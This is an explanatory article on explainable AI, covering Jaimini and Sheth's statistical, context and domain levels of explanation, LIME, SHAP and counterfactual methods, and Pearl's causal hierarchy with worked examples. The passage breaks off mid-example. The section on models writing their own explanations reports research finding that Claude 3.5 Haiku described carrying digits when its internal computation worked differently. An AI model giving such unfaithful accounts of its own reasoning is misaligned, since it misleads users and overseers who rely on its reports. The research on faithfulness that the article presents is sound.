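# Statistical, context and domain explanation of AI outputs, and whether describing the algorithm is enough

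## What it means to explain an AI system's output

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what AI systems produce, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision or a paragraph of text. People need these reasons because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to follow, and doctors and lenders have to act on the results. Researchers disagree about what a reason should contain. Much of the field's work describes how a system got from its input to its output, but some researchers think this is not enough. *CausalKG* (Jaimini and Sheth, 2022) proposed moving from statistical explanation through context explanation to domain explanation, which draws on knowledge of cause and effect in a field such as medicine.

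### One request, several answers

A doctor runs a patient's record through a program that estimates the risk of diabetes. The score comes back high, and the doctor asks why. Any of these would count as an answer:

- The program multiplied the entries in the record by certain stored numbers, added up the results, repeated this over several rounds and arrived at the score.
- The patient's blood glucose and weight pushed the score up, and the patient's age pulled it down.
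- The patient's cells respond poorly to insulin, so sugar stays in the blood.
- The program's past scores have matched what later happened to thousands of similar patients.

The arithmetic and the list of inputs describe the program, while insulin is part of what happens in the patient's body. The track record helps people decide whether to rely on the score, regardless of how the program produced it.

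These answers can diverge. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome to be predicted. A model trained on such data can do well by using the ID number. The explanation about insulin that the doctor receives may then be medically sound but unrelated to the score. The model's track record will also look excellent if the test cases contain the same correlation.

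The answer the doctor wants depends partly on what the doctor expected instead. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 social science publications on explanation and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The doctor may mean "why high rather than low?" or "why high for this patient, when the last one had the same glucose and came out low?" The second question may have a one-line answer, such as a difference in weight, even if a full account of the score would fill pages. Miller also separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification, which is roughly what the track record provides, gives reasons to think the decision is good but may leave out how it was made.

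Explanations also serve different purposes. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) lists four: showing that a decision does not rest on unfair bias, finding faults, improving accuracy, and discovering relationships that the system has learned from data. Finding a fault requires an accurate account of the program. But even a perfect account can teach someone about diabetes, for example, only if what the program learned about diabetes is correct.

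### Models and post hoc explanations

The doctor's program is a trained model, which uses a formula to turn an input into an output. An engineer chooses the general form of the formula but not its numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. Nobody writes a rule about glucose, so if the model contains one, it exists as a pattern spread across the weights.

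A model's owner can see its weights, but they are hard to interpret. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network has 941 weights. A printout of all 941, with the order of the arithmetic, would completely describe the computation but help almost nobody. Language models, which produce text, are far larger. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), such a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does. A description of the computation can also be short, such as "The model adds a score for glucose to a score for weight", provided it is true of the model.

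Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model that approximates it. Complex models therefore need post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The common methods produce quite different kinds of explanation.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, returns a short list of inputs, each with a weight for or against the prediction. It makes many altered copies of the record by blanking out entries, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor uses their own medical knowledge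 to decide whether that makes sense.

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, also gives every input a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Suppose the average patient scores 0.35 and this patient scores 0.80. Glucose might receive +0.30, weight +0.20 and age −0.05. SHAP calculates these numbers by revealing the inputs one at a time, measuring how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averaging those changes over every order in which the inputs could appear. Exact values take a lot of computation, so in practice people approximate them.

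An explanation of an image model's output is usually a heat map. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) marks the regions of a picture that raised the model's score for a given label, such as "dog". *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022), a study of how doctors assess such explanations, notes that the map for a given picture depends on the network's design and on which layer the user selects, so some maps may help a reader and others may not.

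Wachter and colleagues explain a score by finding the smallest change to the record that would have produced a different one. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights to fit past cases, their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the record. They tried it on a model of diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage. For one woman, they found that a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3 would have given her a score of 0.51.

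All of these methods work by running or inspecting the model, and none brings in outside facts about diabetes. Wachter and colleagues state that their statements describe a system's beliefs, which need not reflect reality. They compare the system to someone who thinks Capricorns are especially trustworthy. It may be true that this person would trust a given man less had he been born in another month, but that isn't evidence that Capricorns are more trustworthy.

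### When the model writes its own explanation

If the system is a language model, the doctor can ask the model itself the question and get a fluent answer. That answer is more output from the same model, and it may mix claims about the computation, the inputs, the patient's body and the reasons for confidence without indicating which sentence is about which.

Researchers judge an explanation by its plausibility, which is how well it convinces the reader, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a layperson persuaded by the technical vocabulary of an explanation whose flawed reasoning a doctor would spot.

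An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When it added 36 and 59, part of the computation resembled a lookup table, with a component for adding something near 36 to something near 60, while other components did the calculating. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one reason not to count written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. In its sample of recent papers, 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on such reasoning as an account of the model's computation to support central claims. The count is an estimate because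 a language model classified the papers.

The problem looks worse on some tests than on others. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) had six language models, mostly small or older ones, answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. It then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. This test is harsh because a case history often contains several clues to one diagnosis, so a model may use a clue and still give the same answer without it.

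*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more modest standard, which is whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, such as a heart patient of a different age. The observers were also language models. Explanations from all 18 models tested helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the errors the observers made without them. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong.

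Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special access to its own workings. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has none, because the same process produces both the answer and the explanation, with no separate view of that process. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence against the idea that the explanations are mere guesswork, but it does not quite establish self-knowledge, since the same training shaped both the model's answers and its explanations.

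### Causes, and three kinds of question about them

Explaining the answer about insulin requires other tools, because the answer concerns causes in the world. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard ones. Three variables from an example that Jaimini and Sheth use are enough to illustrate them: the day's temperature, ice cream sales and drownings. Hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and to swim, so sales and drownings rise together, though neither causes the other.

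In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. In this case, arrows run from temperature to both sales and drownings. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either causing the other.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives the way its direct causes and some unobserved factors produce it:

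temperature ← f₁(U₁)

sales ← f₂(temperature, U₂)

drownings ← f₃(temperature, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything outside the graph, such as a price cut at the ice cream stand or a lifeguard's day off, and the causal model also specifies how likely their values are. The equations use arrows instead of equals signs because temperature produces sales, and we can't reverse the equation to treat sales as a cause of temperature.

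The do-operator represents an action from outside. Computing do(sales = high) means replacing the equation for sales with the value "high" and leaving the other equations alone. The temperature doesn't change, so drownings don't either. Observing high sales, however, is evidence of a hot day and so of more drownings. P(drownings | sales = high) therefore differs from P(drownings | do(sales = high)).

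Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who pioneered this approach, distinguishes three kinds of question, listed here from easiest to hardest. Questions about association concern what goes with what, such as whether drownings are more common on days when ice cream sells well. Questions about intervention concern what happens if we act, such as whether closing the ice cream stands would reduce drownings. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a swimmer who drowned last Saturday, when it was hot, would have lived had the day been cold. A theorem shows that answers to the easier kinds do not in general settle the harder ones.

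"Counterfactual" has a second use, as Carloni and colleagues warn. In explainable AI, a "counterfactual explanation" is a nearest-alternative input of the kind that Wachter and colleagues compute. Editing the insulin figure in a record and running the model again shows how the model behaves. It doesn't show what would happen if the patient's insulin level changed, since glucose, weight and other things may change along with it.

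The doctor's request leaves two questions open. The first is what the levels of explanation are, from identifying correlations to stating what caused this patient's condition, and whether they form a single scale when some answers are about the model and others are about the patient. The second is whether an accurate, readable description of the computation can be all the explanation a user needs.

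## The proposal: from statistical to context to domain explanation

Jaimini and Sheth put their levels on a single scale. Their short article, *CausalKG*, sketches a research programme more than it reports results. It grew out of an earlier paper by Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021), *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, which objected that most methods produce "system oriented explanations". These connect an output to low-level features such as single words or trace the activity inside a network. Doctors think in terms of symptoms, diagnoses and clinical guidelines, so the group wanted explanations to draw on that knowledge, stored explicitly in a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts such as "insomnia is a symptom of depression". *CausalKG* concentrates on facts about causes.

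### Model-based and domain explainability

Jaimini and Sheth distinguish model-based explainability, which covers methods such as LIME and SHAP, from domain explainability, which answers "why" and "what if" questions about the results in terms that people understand. They argue that data and statistics are not enough for domain explainability, so someone has to supply outside knowledge. For a model that predicts disease, they suggest a medical guideline, which the system would use to generate a causal explanation of the prediction.

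They then say that "explainability" will mean domain explainability from that point on, which leaves LIME and SHAP without a place in the rest of the article. A few pages later they introduce the three levels, with domain explanation at the top. They don't say whether a SHAP score counts as statistical explanation or falls outside the scale.

### The three levels and a car crash

Statistical explanation uses methods such as correlation to account for things that occur together. It can mislead, as when ice cream sales correlate with drownings. Context explanation adds background that the data may leave out, especially confounders. Once these are in a causal graph, people can ask what would follow from an action. Domain explanation uses data, knowledge of the field and counterfactual reasoning to explain the underlying causal relations. Its typical question is "Was it action A which led to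 this effect?"

The article's main example is a collision on a highway, with one question for each level:

- **Statistical:** How likely is a vehicle to crash if the driver is distracted?
- **Context:** What if the driver is distracted?
- **Domain:** Was the collision due to phone use or to slippery roads?

An analyst could answer the statistical question by counting the crashes among all trips with a distracted driver. The context question sounds almost the same, but it is about the effect of distraction itself. If people who phone while driving also tend to drive fast, the count mixes the effects of phoning and speed, and the analyst has to separate them.

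The domain question concerns one crash that has already happened. Jaimini and Sheth cite US government figures for 2019, which attribute 3,142 fatal accidents to distracted driving and 2,569 to rain, but an insurer can't use these totals to decide what caused a particular collision when the driver was on the phone and the road was wet.

The crash questions make the levels look more sharply defined than they are. One of the article's examples of context explanation, "What if I had taken action B instead?", concerns a past action, so it is a counterfactual question in Pearl's sense. The article also says observational data can "assist with" all three crash questions, although its main argument is that the harder ones need causal knowledge too.

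The standard for domain explanation is also too strict. Jaimini and Sheth attribute to the philosopher David Hume the view that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for its effect. By that definition, phone use would never cause a crash, because cars also crash when nobody is on the phone and most calls made while driving end safely. A more workable test is whether this crash would have happened without the call, with the wet road and everything else unchanged. The answer to "phone or road?" might then be "both", if neither alone would have caused the crash.

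### Building a causal knowledge graph

Jaimini and Sheth propose a causal knowledge graph to answer such questions. Existing knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet contain causal facts but store each one as a single link of the form "A causes B".

Suppose a graph contains only the link "distraction causes collision". A reader can't tell from it whether distraction raises the risk slightly or enormously, or how distraction leads to a collision. A device that holds the car in its lane would prevent many of these crashes if distracted drivers crash because they drift into the next lane, but it would hardly help if they crash because they brake too late. The link is true in both cases, so a reader can't use it to predict how much the device would help.

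Construction starts with a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph that gives the probability of each value of a variable for every combination of its direct causes. In the driving network, phone use can cause distraction, and rain or snow can make the road slippery. Distraction or a slippery road can cause a sudden lane change, which can cause a collision. The method needs this network and data from the field as inputs, so somebody must already have worked out what causes what.

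The next component is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines what kinds of things a graph can contain and how they can be related. The causal ontology has three classes: treatment (the cause), outcome (the effect) and mediator (a step between the two). If distraction leads to a lane change that causes a collision, the lane change is the mediator. Jaimini and Sheth add these causal terms to an existing ontology for driving scenes.

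These labels depend on which causal link is under discussion. In *An Ontology Design Pattern for Representing Causality*, Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2023) therefore treat them as roles that an event plays within one link. In their example, rain makes the pavement wet, and wet pavement becomes slippery. The wetness is an effect of the rain, a cause of the slipperiness, and the mediator between the two. They also distinguish general events, such as "patient is coughing", from particular ones, such as "John Doe is coughing". A graph needs particular events to contain facts about a single crash.

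The last step is to estimate from driving data how strongly each cause affects the outcome, both in total and along separate routes, and to store the results. RDF, the standard web format for knowledge graphs, makes this awkward, because an RDF statement has exactly three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. "Distraction causes collision" uses up all three. An engineer can get round this by creating an extra node to represent the causal link and attaching the details to that node, but the graph becomes harder to read. RDF*, an extension of the format, lets a whole statement serve as the subject of another one:

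«distraction causes collision» hasEffectWeight 0.7

«distraction causes collision» hasMediator laneChange

The 0.7 here is made up. In the 2023 version, Jaimini and colleagues deliberately define such weights loosely. Depending on the application, a weight may be a number from 0 to 1 or a label such as "strong".

Jaimini and Sheth give two reasons for going beyond the Bayesian network. A knowledge graph contains many other facts about the field, so it may suggest possible causes that the network's designers overlooked. It is also easier to turn into explanations that people can read. These are sensible reasons, but a stored weight applies only to the question it was computed for. If an investigator asks about a new combination of phone use, rain and speed, a program has to calculate the answer from the causal model.

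### Two definitions of domain explanation

Jaimini and Sheth define domain explanation as explaining "the results generated by the ML models" when they contrast it with LIME and SHAP, but as explaining causal relations in the field when they place it at the top of their scale.

Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes and hits a van. Under the definition about results, a domain explanation would be the reason the software ordered the lane change. Under the definition about the field, it would be the reason the collision happened, such as an icy road and a van in the blind spot. An accident investigator would probably want both. But the investigator can't learn from the ice what the software did with its camera images, and the software may have changed lanes for an unrelated reason.

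One of the article's questions is about the software, namely whether an autonomous vehicle would stop or keep moving if a pedestrian crossed the road illegally. But the three questions that illustrate the levels are about a distracted driver, a phone and a slippery road, and none of them involves an AI system.

Jaimini and Sheth do not provide a worked example, which might have joined the two definitions. They never show a trained model producing an output that the causal graph then explains. They say that the driving graph demonstrates explainability, and support this with a list of questions about collisions that the graph could help to answer. They justify the progression by what users need to trust a model, but they did not test any explanations on users, and the article gives no evidence for the claim about trust. Their construction does make a good case that a causal link should include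 its strength and its intermediate steps.

### Other ways of ordering explanations

Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018) had already used Pearl's three kinds of question as levels of explanation in *Machine Learning Interpretability*. They proposed statistical, interventional and counterfactual levels and gave a formula for each. The first two formulas distinguish seeing x, such as high ice cream sales, from setting it. The counterfactual formula, p(yₓ | x′, y′), gives the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that we actually saw x′ and y′.

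Unlike the crash questions, their sample questions are about a model, in this case a classifier, which sorts cases into classes. Which features matter most? How does the output change if we set a feature to a value that never occurs in the data? How would the output have changed if some feature had been absent?

Karim and colleagues, however, outline a procedure for finding real causes beyond the model. An analyst trains a classifier, keeps the features most strongly correlated with the output, and then looks for causes among them with the help of experts. But if two inputs carry much the same information, the classifier may rely on one of them, and the analyst may discard the other even if it is the actual cause. Karim and colleagues call the framework hypothetical and report no experiment.

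They also state that only functional or structural equation models can answer counterfactual questions. This is a problem for *CausalKG*, which starts from a causal Bayesian network. Such a network can show how often distracted drivers crash on wet roads, but generally not whether a particular driver on a particular road would have crashed without the phone.

Jaimini and Sheth renamed the levels. "Interventional" and "counterfactual" refer to the kind of question asked, while "context" and "domain" refer to the knowledge used to answer it. On their scale the two rise together, but they don't have to. The nearest-alternative method of Wachter and colleagues answers a "what if" question about a diabetes model without using any medical knowledge, and someone can use a medical textbook to answer a plain question about association, such as how common coughing is among people with asthma. Naming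 the confounders also takes some knowledge of the field, so the type of knowledge does little to distinguish context explanation from domain explanation.

Other researchers have ordered explanations without using Pearl's questions at all. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, adapted their levels from research on animal behaviour, in which a monkey's alarm call may be an automatic reaction or may come from a belief that a predator is near. Their levels explain an agent, such as a self-driving car:

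- A reactive explanation gives the inputs that led to a decision.
- A disposition explanation adds the agent's goals and beliefs.
- A social explanation adds what the agent predicts about other people's intentions.
- A cultural explanation adds what the agent assumes other people expect of it.

A separate meta-explanation covers how the system produced its explanation.

Dazeley and colleagues apply the proposal to an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. They offer four possible explanations, only as illustrations: the car failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, it was keeping to its lane for an approaching exit, it predicted that the person would give way, or it assumed that the person expected it to continue. According to preliminary findings they cite, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed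 to brake hard, but its emergency braking was switched off to prevent erratic driving. None of the four explanations fits these findings, and much of the explanation lies in how people had set up the car.

On this scale, many counterfactual questions belong at the bottom. "Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?" is about how an agent responds to its inputs, and a developer can often answer it by changing an input and running the model again. But nobody can rerun last week's crash with the phone switched off to see whether it would still have happened. The difficulty of a counterfactual depends on whether it is about a model or about the world, which largely explains why Dazeley and colleagues place this form of question lowest and Jaimini and Sheth place it highest.

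The upper levels also apply only to some systems. Dazeley and colleagues consider it fairly meaningless to ask an image classifier or a decision tree about its motivations, so a program that scores diabetes risk would stay at the reactive level, though its explanations might still be excellent.

In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020), Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues were more interested in how an explanation reaches a person. They defined numbered levels of explanation, modelled on the levels of driving automation. A system at Level 0 gives no explanation, and one at Level 1 gives a single type, such as a heat map. Level 2 adds an alternative type, such as a sentence of text. At Level 3 the system fits the explanation to what the person knows, so a patient and a therapist receive different accounts of the same treatment.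 At Level 4 the person can ask follow-up questions. They put LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM at Level 1 and knew of no system at Level 3 or 4.

A current chatbot arguably meets the description of Level 4, since it can adjust its wording to the reader and continue the conversation for as long as the reader likes. It can still misreport its own computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying digits. An explanation can therefore rank high on this scale and still have low faithfulness or be based entirely on spurious correlations.

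Atakishiyev and colleagues also distinguish explaining a mechanism from explaining a meaning, separately from their levels. In their example, a system concludes that Socrates is mortal from the premises "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". One explanation shows how a rule of logic combines the premises, and another explains what it is to be a man and to be mortal. The distinction resembles the one between model-based and domain explainability, but here neither explanation outranks the other. Someone debugging the system wants the mechanism, while someone interested in Socrates wants the meaning. This seems better than a single scale, because the two explanations answer different questions.

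### The programme after 2022

In *Causal Neurosymbolic AI* (2024), Jaimini, Henson and Sheth set out the programme again under a new name. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit knowledge such as the facts in a knowledge graph, and their version adds causes. They keep Pearl's ordering of association, intervention and counterfactuals, illustrate it with aspirin and headaches, and say that moving from each level to the next improves explainability, but they don't test this. The paper makes little use of their own earlier ordering, and the terms statistical, context and domain explanation do not appear in it.

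Their new design has three layers. The bottom layer contains data and expert knowledge. The middle layer merges a causal knowledge graph with a general knowledge graph of the field. The top layer turns the combined graph into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its items, so that a program can predict missing causal links.

The example is a production line where four robots assemble a toy rocket. If a rocket comes out incomplete, the system should help find the reason, such as a robot arm that failed to pick up a part or a conveyor belt that broke down. Here the AI system is a tool for explaining a fault in the factory, so the example is clearly about explaining the world. The 2022 article went back and forth between that and explaining a model's results.

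The experiments suggest the same thing. *CausalLP* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024) defines "causal explanation" as a prediction task in which the program is given an event and has to name the type of event that caused it. For a cylinder that starts to move, the right answer might be "hit". The paper tests the program on a dataset of simulated videos of colliding cubes, balls and cylinders. Human annotators had rated how far one event was responsible for another, on a scale from 1 to 5. *HyperCausalLP* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024) adds mediators and reports an average improvement of 5.94% in ranking the correct answers, though the version with mediators also used a different learning method.

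These scores measure how well a program fills gaps in a graph. The annotators judged the collisions and never saw an explanation of an AI system's output. The program also relies on embeddings, which are about as hard to interpret as the weights of any other trained model. If it answers "hit", a user learns something about the cylinder but not how the program reached that answer.

Explanation has remained one aim of the programme among several. One of the four themes of CausalNeSy's *Workshop on Causal Neuro-symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Jaimini, Henson and Sheth helped to organise, grouped explanation with trust, fairness and accountability. In an interview for the podcast Data Skeptic (2025), Jaimini discussed causal strengths and richer causal links, with AI explainability and healthcare among the applications. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) also treats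 association, intervention and counterfactuals as levels of causal reasoning, but does not present them as levels of explanation.

The 2026 conference IDWSDS still lists explainable AI and causal knowledge graphs as Jaimini's research focus. Jaimini's personal website describes the goal as "user-explainable causal models and systems", with applications in manufacturing and in predicting the health of children with asthma. It lists transparent explanations of black-box models, the starting point in 2022, among further uses the framework might have.

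## What separates association, intervention and counterfactual

In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl points out that a causal model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about intervention and association. The symbols are P(y | x) for association, P(y | do(x)) for intervention and P(yₓ | x′, y′) for a counterfactual, where x′ and y′ are what actually happened.

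*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines association, intervention and counterfactual using a structural causal model. Let u be one complete setting of the unobserved factors. Given u, the model's equations determine every other variable, so each u fully describes one possible case, such as a particular day or patient.

An analyst finds the probability of an observation by adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which the equations produce it. For an intervention, the analyst does the same with the equations as altered by the do-operator. For a counterfactual, the analyst applies both the original and the altered equations to the same cases. The analyst keeps the cases in which the original equations give what actually happened, then finds the share of them in which the altered equations give the outcome of interest.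 Counterfactuals are hard to check against data because a patient, for example, either took the drug or didn't, so nobody observes both results.

### Ice cream and drownings in numbers

Suppose that half of all days are hot. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cold days. Somebody drowns on 10% of hot days and 2% of cold days, whatever the sales. Over 1,000 typical days, this gives:

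| Type of day | Days | Days with a drowning |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, high sales | 400 | 40 |
| Hot, low sales | 100 | 10 |
| Cold, high sales | 100 | 2 |
| Cold, low sales | 400 | 8 |

Drownings occur on 42 of the 500 days with high sales (8.4%) and on 18 of the 500 days with low sales (3.6%). These percentages are the answers to the question about association.

Suppose the town gives ice cream away so that "sales" are high every day. Half the days are still hot, so the chance of a drowning is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The chance is also 6% if the town closes every ice cream stand instead, so sales have no effect on drownings.

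The calculation is an instance of the adjustment formula:

P(drowning | do(sales)) = Σ P(drowning | sales, temperature) × P(temperature)

The formula sums over hot and cold days and weights the drowning rate on hot days by their share of all days, which is 50%. Plain counting uses the same drowning rates but gives hot days a weight of 80%, because that is their share of the days with high sales.

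The formula gives the right answer only if the analyst adjusts for the right variables, and the table doesn't show which ones are right. The same 1,000 days would fit a causal model in which ice cream sales heat the air and hot air leads to drownings. In that case, giving ice cream away would raise the chance of a drowning to 8.4%. People reject this model because they know that ice cream sales don't heat the air. The town could instead close the stands on randomly chosen days and compare the chance of a drowning with and without ice cream. It would be about 6% either way, even if nobody had thought of temperature.

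An association can point in the opposite direction from the effect of an action. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. The drug helps the quarter of patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors usually prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in resistant patients.

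The counterfactual answers show why the doctors' practice is still good. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. Under the doctors' choices, 44% of all patients survive, which is more than would survive if everyone or no one were treated.

### What experiments leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues could give exact counterfactual answers because they had written the equations. Researchers who have only data, even from perfect experiments, may be unable to find those answers, as an example with two fair coins shows.

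Let X be 1 if a patient gets a drug and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. One coin decides X. The other coin, U, stands for something about the patient that nobody can observe. Compare two causal models:

- **Model A:** Y = U. The drug does nothing.
- **Model B:** Y = X XOR U, which means that the patient recovers if exactly one of X and U is 1. Patients with U = 0 recover only with the drug, and patients with U = 1 recover only without it.

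The two models produce the same hospital records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of drug or no drug and recovery or no recovery. They also produce the same results in a randomised trial, where half of the patients in each group recover. In model B, the drug rescues as many people as it harms.

If a patient got the drug and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1), then under model A, U must be 1, and the patient would have recovered without the drug. Under model B, U must be 0, and the patient would not have recovered without it. The probability that the drug was needed is therefore 0 under model A and 1 under model B, and a larger trial won't help to choose between them.

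*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who recovered after treatment in a clinical trial. The trial can measure the average effect of the treatment, but no experiment can prove or disprove that Alice would have stayed ill without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which generalises the coin example. For almost every structural causal model, there is another with all the same associations but a different result for some intervention. There is also one with all the same associations and the same result for every intervention, but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

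Experimental results are sometimes enough to answer a counterfactual question, whereas associations alone are never enough to determine the effect of an intervention. For example, if Y always copies X, experiments will reveal this, and it follows that Y would have been different in any particular case if X had been.

The theorem concerns what data can settle without further assumptions. It does not rule out learning about causes from data, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it that way. If an analyst has the correct causal graph and no hidden factor affects two of its variables, observational data are enough to work out the effect of any intervention in the graph, which is how the adjustment formula gave 6%. The theorem also doesn't mean that every counterfactual is unanswerable, since two causal models may disagree about one question and agree about many others. "Almost every"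 refers to a mathematical space of causal models, which need not resemble the systems people care about. Engineers design light switches and brakes to respond predictably, so such systems may be close to the exceptional cases.

The coin problem can also arise for AI output. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program then picks one at random. The probabilities don't determine whether the system would have given the same answer to a slightly different prompt with the same luck in the draw. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that many causal models fit the same probabilities but can give very different counterfactuals, even among models that meet a stability condition some researchers have proposed. Someone who knows exactly how the program turned random numbers into words could include that procedure in the causal model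 and rerun it.

### Was it the phone or the slippery road?

With a few invented numbers, an investigator can answer the domain question about the highway collision. Suppose that the driver was on the phone and the road was slippery. For a trip like this one, let the chance that phone use alone would be enough to cause a collision be 0.2, and the chance that the road alone would be enough be 0.1. These chances are independent, and nothing else causes collisions. As an equation:

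collision ← (phone and U₁) or (road and U₂)

U₁ is true with probability 0.2 and U₂ with probability 0.1. They stand for circumstances nobody recorded, such as where the driver was looking or how worn the tyres were. There are four possibilities:

| Phone alone enough? | Road alone enough? | Probability | Probability given a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.64 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.29 |
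| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.07 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. **Abduction** uses what happened to update beliefs about the unobserved factors. A collision occurred, which rules out the last row. The other three rows add up to 0.28, the chance of a collision, and dividing each by 0.28 gives the last column.
2. **Action** changes the equations to match the question. To ask about the phone, the investigator sets phone use to "no" and leaves the road slippery.
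3. **Prediction** works out the result with the updated beliefs. Without the phone, the collision disappears in the first row but still happens in the second and third.

The probability that the phone was necessary for the crash is therefore 0.64. Repeating the last two steps with a dry road gives a probability of 0.29 that the wet road was necessary. In the remaining 7% of cases, either one alone would have been enough to cause the crash, so removing only one would not have prevented it.

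These figures add up to 1 only because the equation leaves out collisions that need both the phone and the road. Suppose there is also a 0.1 chance of a circumstance in which the combination causes a collision, perhaps because a distracted driver brakes late and a slippery road lengthens the stop. The phone's probability rises to 0.72 and the road's to 0.43, which total more than 1 because some crashes needed both. Splitting the blame into percentages that add up to 100 would misrepresent such a case.

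### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general definitions. The probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, in a case where neither occurred. In symbols, with a prime meaning "not":

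probability of necessity = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

probability of sufficiency = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

In the first collision example, the phone's probability of necessity is 0.64 and its probability of sufficiency is 0.2. Most of the crashes would not have happened without the call, but most calls on that road end safely. An insurer handling one claim cares about necessity, while someone deciding whether to answer the phone on a wet road should care about sufficiency. Tian and Pearl argue that an adequate explanation should consider both. The driver had to leave home that morning for the crash to happen, but that would be a useless explanation because leaving home rarely leads to a crash.

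An investigator may not know the equation but still have good crash rates. Suppose that, on slippery roads, 28% of trips with phone use end in a collision, against 10% of trips without it. Tian and Pearl show that these rates give the probability of necessity under two assumptions:

probability of necessity = (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.28 = 0.64

The first assumption is that there is no confounding, so drivers who phone would crash as often as other drivers if they didn't phone. The second is that phone use never prevents a collision. It fails if a call sometimes keeps a sleepy driver awake, and then the rates show only that the probability is between 0.64 and 1. For the wet road, the range is 0.29 to 1, and the road quite likely does prevent some collisions, because many drivers slow down in the wet.

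According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a party responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least one half, so an exposure that meets this test was probably necessary for the harm. But a smaller increase doesn't show that the exposure was probably harmless in a particular case. For example, the slippery road raises the collision rate only from 20% to 28%, but it could still have been necessary for most of the collisions if it also prevented others.

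Combining experimental and observational data can sometimes remove the need for such assumptions. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it. When patients chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users died and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. The drug looks nearly harmless in the trial and appears to save lives in the second study.

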